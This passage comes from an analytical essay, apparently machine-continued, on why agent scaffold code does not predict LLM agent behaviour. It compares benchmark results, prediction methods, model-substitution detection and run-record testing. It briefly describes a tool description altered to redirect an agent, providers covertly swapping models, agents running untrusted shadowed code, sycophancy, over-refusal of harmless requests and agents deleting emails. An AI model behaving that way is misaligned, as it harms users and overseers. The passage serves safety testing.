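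The code also doesn't reveal how much a particular model will lose, or whether it will lose anything:

| Model | Safe answers, direct use | Change with map-reduce, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (without sycophancy) | 89.6% | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +0.9 |

The model's starting score doesn't help much in predicting the scaffold's effect either. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro had the two highest scores with direct use, but only Opus 4.6's score fell much. On the sycophancy questions, the same code moved the scores of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in opposite directions.

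Gringras also registered predictions before collecting the data, which offers a rare check on how well someone who knows a scaffold's design can forecast its effects. Four predictions concerned particular benchmarks:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The critic reduces sycophancy | Correct, by 2.1 points |
| Scaffolds produce more "unknown" answers when the passage doesn't contain the answer | True of the critic (96.8% to 98.6%) but not of the reason-and-act loop |
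| The critic makes models refuse more harmless requests | A rise from 30.9% to 32.0%, which could be chance |
| Scaffolds don't change TruthfulQA scores | Wrong: the critic raised them by 4.1 points and map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 |

Only the prediction about sycophancy held, though those about "unknown" answers and refusals were at least partly right. Four predictions are too few to measure anyone's forecasting ability, but map-reduce had its largest average effect on TruthfulQA, the benchmark where Gringras had predicted no effect. The missing options offered a ready explanation once the results were in, so the code was much more useful for explaining this result than for predicting it.

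### Where the code does predict behaviour

Some agents leave the model far less freedom than others. In a fixed pipeline such as Agentless, the code determines the order of steps, and a program can sometimes also predict whether a workflow will succeed. *GLOW* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) represents a workflow as a graph in which each node is a model call with its prompt, and the arrows show which outputs go into which later calls. One neural network processes the structure of the graph, and a language model trained on graph problems processes a written description of it. GLOW combines their results with the task to predict whether the workflow will produce the right answer.

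Programs that design workflows automatically can use such predictions instead of running every candidate. GLOW cut the time one of these programs took by 98.7%, while the average score of the resulting workflows across three datasets fell by only 0.031.

That is a large saving, but GLOW must first learn from workflows that somebody has already run and labelled as successes or failures. *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (2025) trains its predictor, which also uses the workflow's code, on a small set of measured results. Those results depend on the model that produced them, so the predictions may not hold for a different model. Both methods also assume a graph without loops, which excludes any agent that keeps calling tools until it decides to stop. They predict whether the answer will be right, which reveals little about what the agent does along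 the way.

Limits that a scaffold enforces, such as a working rule that blocks `git push`, hold for any model, but the code doesn't reveal how often a model will run into them. In Vats and Golev's experiment, for example, OpenCode had no cap on turns. Of the 48 runs with a recorded turn count for each model, 6 with Qwen and 14 with MiniMax lasted 40 turns or more. A programmer who added a 40-turn cap could tell from the code that no run would go past it, but would need the run records to know that it would cut off about one run in eight with Qwen and three in ten with MiniMax.

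Some tendencies carry over between models. Vats and Golev found the same failure patterns with both Qwen and MiniMax, and Zhang and colleagues found that OpenCode had the best overall results across three models. These findings are a reasonable starting point for someone running a new model in a familiar scaffold. But researchers discovered them by running agents, and they tested only two or three models, so the patterns could easily fail to hold for the next one.

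### Agent Behavior Maps

Since the code doesn't contain $\pi$, Fujikawa and colleagues measure it directly, without letting the agent act. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect recordings of earlier runs. Theirs were 500 runs, with 10,388 steps, that two models had produced in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.
2. At each recorded step, build the context that the agent's own scaffold would have made from the history, and calculate the probability that its model gives to the recorded action.
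3. Take the logarithms of these probabilities and subtract the agent's own average from each. This is called centring.
4. Compare the resulting lists of numbers for different agents. If $z_{i,k}$ is agent $i$'s centred number for step $k$, and there are $M$ steps, the distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}(z_{i,k} - z_{j,k})^2}$$

A made-up example with three recorded actions shows what centring does. It uses logarithms to base 2 to keep the numbers round.

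| Agent | Probability of each recorded action | Logarithms | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | −1, −2, −3 | 1, 0, −1 |
| B | 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 | −2, −3, −4 | 1, 0, −1 |
| C | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | −3, −2, −1 | −1, 0, 1 |

Agent B gives every action half the probability that A does. Centring removes this uniform difference, so the distance between A and B is zero. Agent C gives the last action a high probability and the first a low one, and its distance from A is $\sqrt{(4 + 0 + 4)/3} \approx 1.6$.

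Fujikawa and colleagues mapped 100 open-weight models in this way, all in the same simple scaffold. They then predicted each model's success rate on new tasks from its position on the map and the measured results of the other 99. For comparison, they also predicted it from model size (the number of weights). The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

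| New tasks | Model size | Nearest models on the map | Regression on map position | Regression on position and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The map was a much better predictor than size on ALFWorld, where the recordings came from. On MiniWoB++ it was no better than size, and a regression using both was no better than size alone. A model's natural behaviour in a simulated kitchen apparently helps predict how well it will call tools, but is of little use in predicting how well it will use a web page.

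Models that are close on the map tend to act alike. On one ALFWorld task, the researchers compared Gemma 4 31B with its five nearest models on the map and the five closest to it in size. All eleven succeeded. Four of the five neighbours took the same short route as Gemma, while three of the five models of similar size took longer ones. Across the ALFWorld tasks, neighbours on the map acted more alike than models with similar success rates. The similarity faded by about the thirtieth neighbour.

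The method can also estimate the effect of changing the scaffold. For example, adding a planning step moves an agent to a new position on the map. On τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations with simulated users, the researchers summed the movements from two separate changes and compared the result with the movement from making both at once. The summed and actual movements pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. On ALFWorld the median was only 0.63. These sums use separate measurements for each model, so they don't show that a change will move a new model in the same way.

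Agent Behavior Maps therefore support the argument that code alone does not predict behaviour, because their predictions depend on the model's weights. They avoid new runs of the agent in question, but someone still has to run other models to obtain the success rates. The method also needs the probability a model assigns to supplied text. Some commercial services don't return this, and the study covers only open-weight models. Finally, the map reflects only the situations in the recorded runs. If none of them offers a chance to delete an email, the map can't show which models would delete it.

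### What can change while the code stays the same

Instruction files, skills and tool descriptions from outside servers can all change while the scaffold's code stays the same. For example, if the operator of a bug-tracking server added "always notify the customer" to a tool's description, the agent might start emailing customers. *Agents as Software* limits static analysis to what exists before the agent runs, which leaves out any text the scaffold fetches later.

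The model behind a given name can also change. Wang and colleagues developed LIDAR because a provider, a reseller or a compromised router could secretly serve a different model from the one it advertises. The wrong model can also end up in an experiment, as happened with the 2,000 Gemini answers that Gringras left out of the sycophancy results.

A user can repeat LIDAR's tasks from time to time and look for a lasting change. The method stayed fairly accurate when hidden instructions from the provider suppressed or altered the models' statements about their identity. In a test with six models, its accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.2% to 91.7% in mini-SWE-agent. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test it against a provider that trains one model to imitate another, or that sends only some requests to a substitute.

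Training can fit a model to a particular scaffold as well as to particular tools. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reports that a model picks up different preferences from each scaffold it is trained in. In one experiment, the researchers moved a trained model, with its weights unchanged, to a new scaffold whose additional actions made better results possible, and the model succeeded less often. They then gave it the same amount of further training in each scaffold, and the new scaffold produced the best agent. The code of the two scaffolds shows that the new one offers more actions, but whether a model immediately does better with them depends on how it was trained, which the code does not show.

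### Run records, repeated trials and tests of the exact pair

To find out what an agent does, someone has to run it and keep a record, which should include each context, the model's proposals, the actions the scaffold carried out, and the name and version of the model that replied. The final result isn't enough to show what the agent did. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) examined whether agents in mini-SWE-agent would run untrusted code through module shadowing, in which a program loads a file instead of the library it needs because the two have the same name. The researchers used harmless code that left a marker when it ran, and checked the system for the marker separately. They concluded that the agent's final answer and the final state of its workspace can't reliably show whether the code ran.

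One record isn't enough either, because the model's responses are random. If an action has probability $p$ in each run, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. After 100 runs without a deletion, the true rate could still be 3%, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 such runs. An enforced rule is therefore far more practical than testing when an action must never happen.

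The tests also need to use the exact model and scaffold that will run together. Opus 4.6 dropped 15.5 points with map-reduce, while Llama 4 improved slightly, so neither a test of Opus 4.6 alone nor a test of map-reduce with Llama 4 would have revealed the drop. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own safety test. In practice, a configuration includes the model and scaffold versions, their settings, the connected tools and the instruction files. The test tasks should resemble the agent's real work, because Zhang and colleagues' results show that a pairing can do better than expected on one benchmark and worse on another.

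Repeating a full test after every update would be expensive. A developer could instead rerun a few short tasks, as LIDAR does, and repeat the full test when the agent's behaviour on them changes. The short tasks would miss changes that affect only situations they don't include, so a developer who knows that the model or scaffold has changed substantially should repeat the full test anyway.
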